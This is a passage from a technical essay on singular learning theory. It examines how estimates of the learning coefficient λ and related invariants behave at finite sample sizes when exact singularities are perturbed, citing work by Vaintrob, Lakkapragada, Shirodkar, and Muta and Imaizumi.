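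The essay gives the exact λ as 64 and concludes that observing it would require an astronomically large dataset. This value is the local λ at a typical parameter with all outgoing weights zero, where the 128 hidden units compute independent functions. The smallest λ in the model is much lower. The formula for tanh networks given earlier yields 260/46, or about 5.65, which depends on only the first twelve odd orders of the Taylor expansion. Near the parameter where all weights are zero, the estimate could therefore level off much sooner than the essay suggests. The objection still holds at the typical parameter, even though that parameter is a regular point, because most of the 128 directions are nearly flat.

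The same effect appears in an experiment by Lakkapragada, who estimated λ for polynomials of degree up to 1,000 fitted to 500 points. Two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval, so with unlimited data this model is regular and λ is half the number of coefficients. The estimates were lower than this, and lowest for the narrowest interval, from −0.5 to 0.5. High powers of x are tiny on that interval. For example, x²⁰ never exceeds one millionth, so its coefficient can change a great deal without a visible effect. This explains the low estimates better than Lakkapragada's explanation that different coefficients give the same function on the interval, which is impossible. Above degree 499, some changes to the coefficients also leave the polynomial's values at all 500 points exactly the same.

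Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, adds that a singularity disappears if the idealised loss is even slightly wrong. One of his examples is approximating a real weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The exact formulas for reduced-rank regression require knowing which singular values are zero. In real networks, the singular values fall off roughly as i^(−α), where i is the rank order and α is between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 100th value is still 16% of the first and the 1,000th is 6%, so there is no natural place to cut off the rank.

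We can see which invariants suffer first by changing the true function of the network abx from zero to δx, where δ is small but not zero. Then K = (ab − δ)² up to a constant factor. The crossing lines become a smooth hyperbola, and every solution has λ = 1/2 and m = 1. On the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the area where K < ε is approximately

4√ε (1 + log(1/√ε)) when √ε is much larger than δ,

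4√ε log(1/δ) when √ε is much smaller than δ.

If δ = 0.01, the network looks like a crossing with m = 2 until n reaches about 10,000. Then the logarithm stops growing, while λ stays at 1/2 throughout. In the network a²bx, the same change raises the smallest λ from 1/4 to 1/2, but an estimate at a fixed n moves gradually between the two values.

### What survives at a finite scale

The best reply to the objection is that estimating λ does not require an exact singularity. The estimate measures how quickly the volume of near-perfect parameters shrinks at a particular tolerance, and this rate exists for any loss function. *Learning zero* accepts this reply and considers the estimators well grounded. Vaintrob also values the measurements but prefers to describe them in thermodynamic terms.

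This reply means accepting that the measured number depends on n, the temperature and the size of the neighbourhood, and so is not a fixed rational property of a solution. An integer such as m is the first to lose its exact meaning, because at tolerance ε each extra unit of m changes the rate by only about 1/log(1/ε), and a slow drift in λ can easily produce the same change. The number of pieces of a solution set has a similar problem, since a tiny change in K can join pieces that used to cross. For the same reason, Shirodkar's slopes of the Fisher information are measurements over a limited range of distances.

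The singular fluctuation ν is better suited to measurement, because the functional variance is defined at every sample size and predicts the gap between training and test loss without reference to a singularity. But none of these studies reports a value of m or ν for a trained network.

The measured rank of the Hessian also depends on which eigenvalues are treated as zero when they decay gradually. Muta and Imaizumi suggest choosing the cutoff using their upper bound on the rank, 2λ. In their GELU networks with weights constructed to compute the zero function, the number of large eigenvalues was roughly at or below the estimated 2λ, although the estimates fluctuated. ReLU networks did not clearly follow the bound, which is proved only for analytic losses.

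Muta and Imaizumi also bound the gap between training and test error for every parameter in a small ball around an exact solution, so the bound applies to a trained network that is only near that solution. The main term is 96√(2λLB/n), where B is the largest possible loss and L measures how sensitive the loss is to the parameters. The proof first obtains this term with the Hessian rank in place of 2λ. Their two regression solutions both have λ = 7 but have Hessian ranks of 12 and 14, so the rank version gives a term about 7% smaller for the rank-12 solution if the constants are equal. With L = B = 1 and λ = 7, the published term falls below the largest possible loss only when n exceeds about 129,000.
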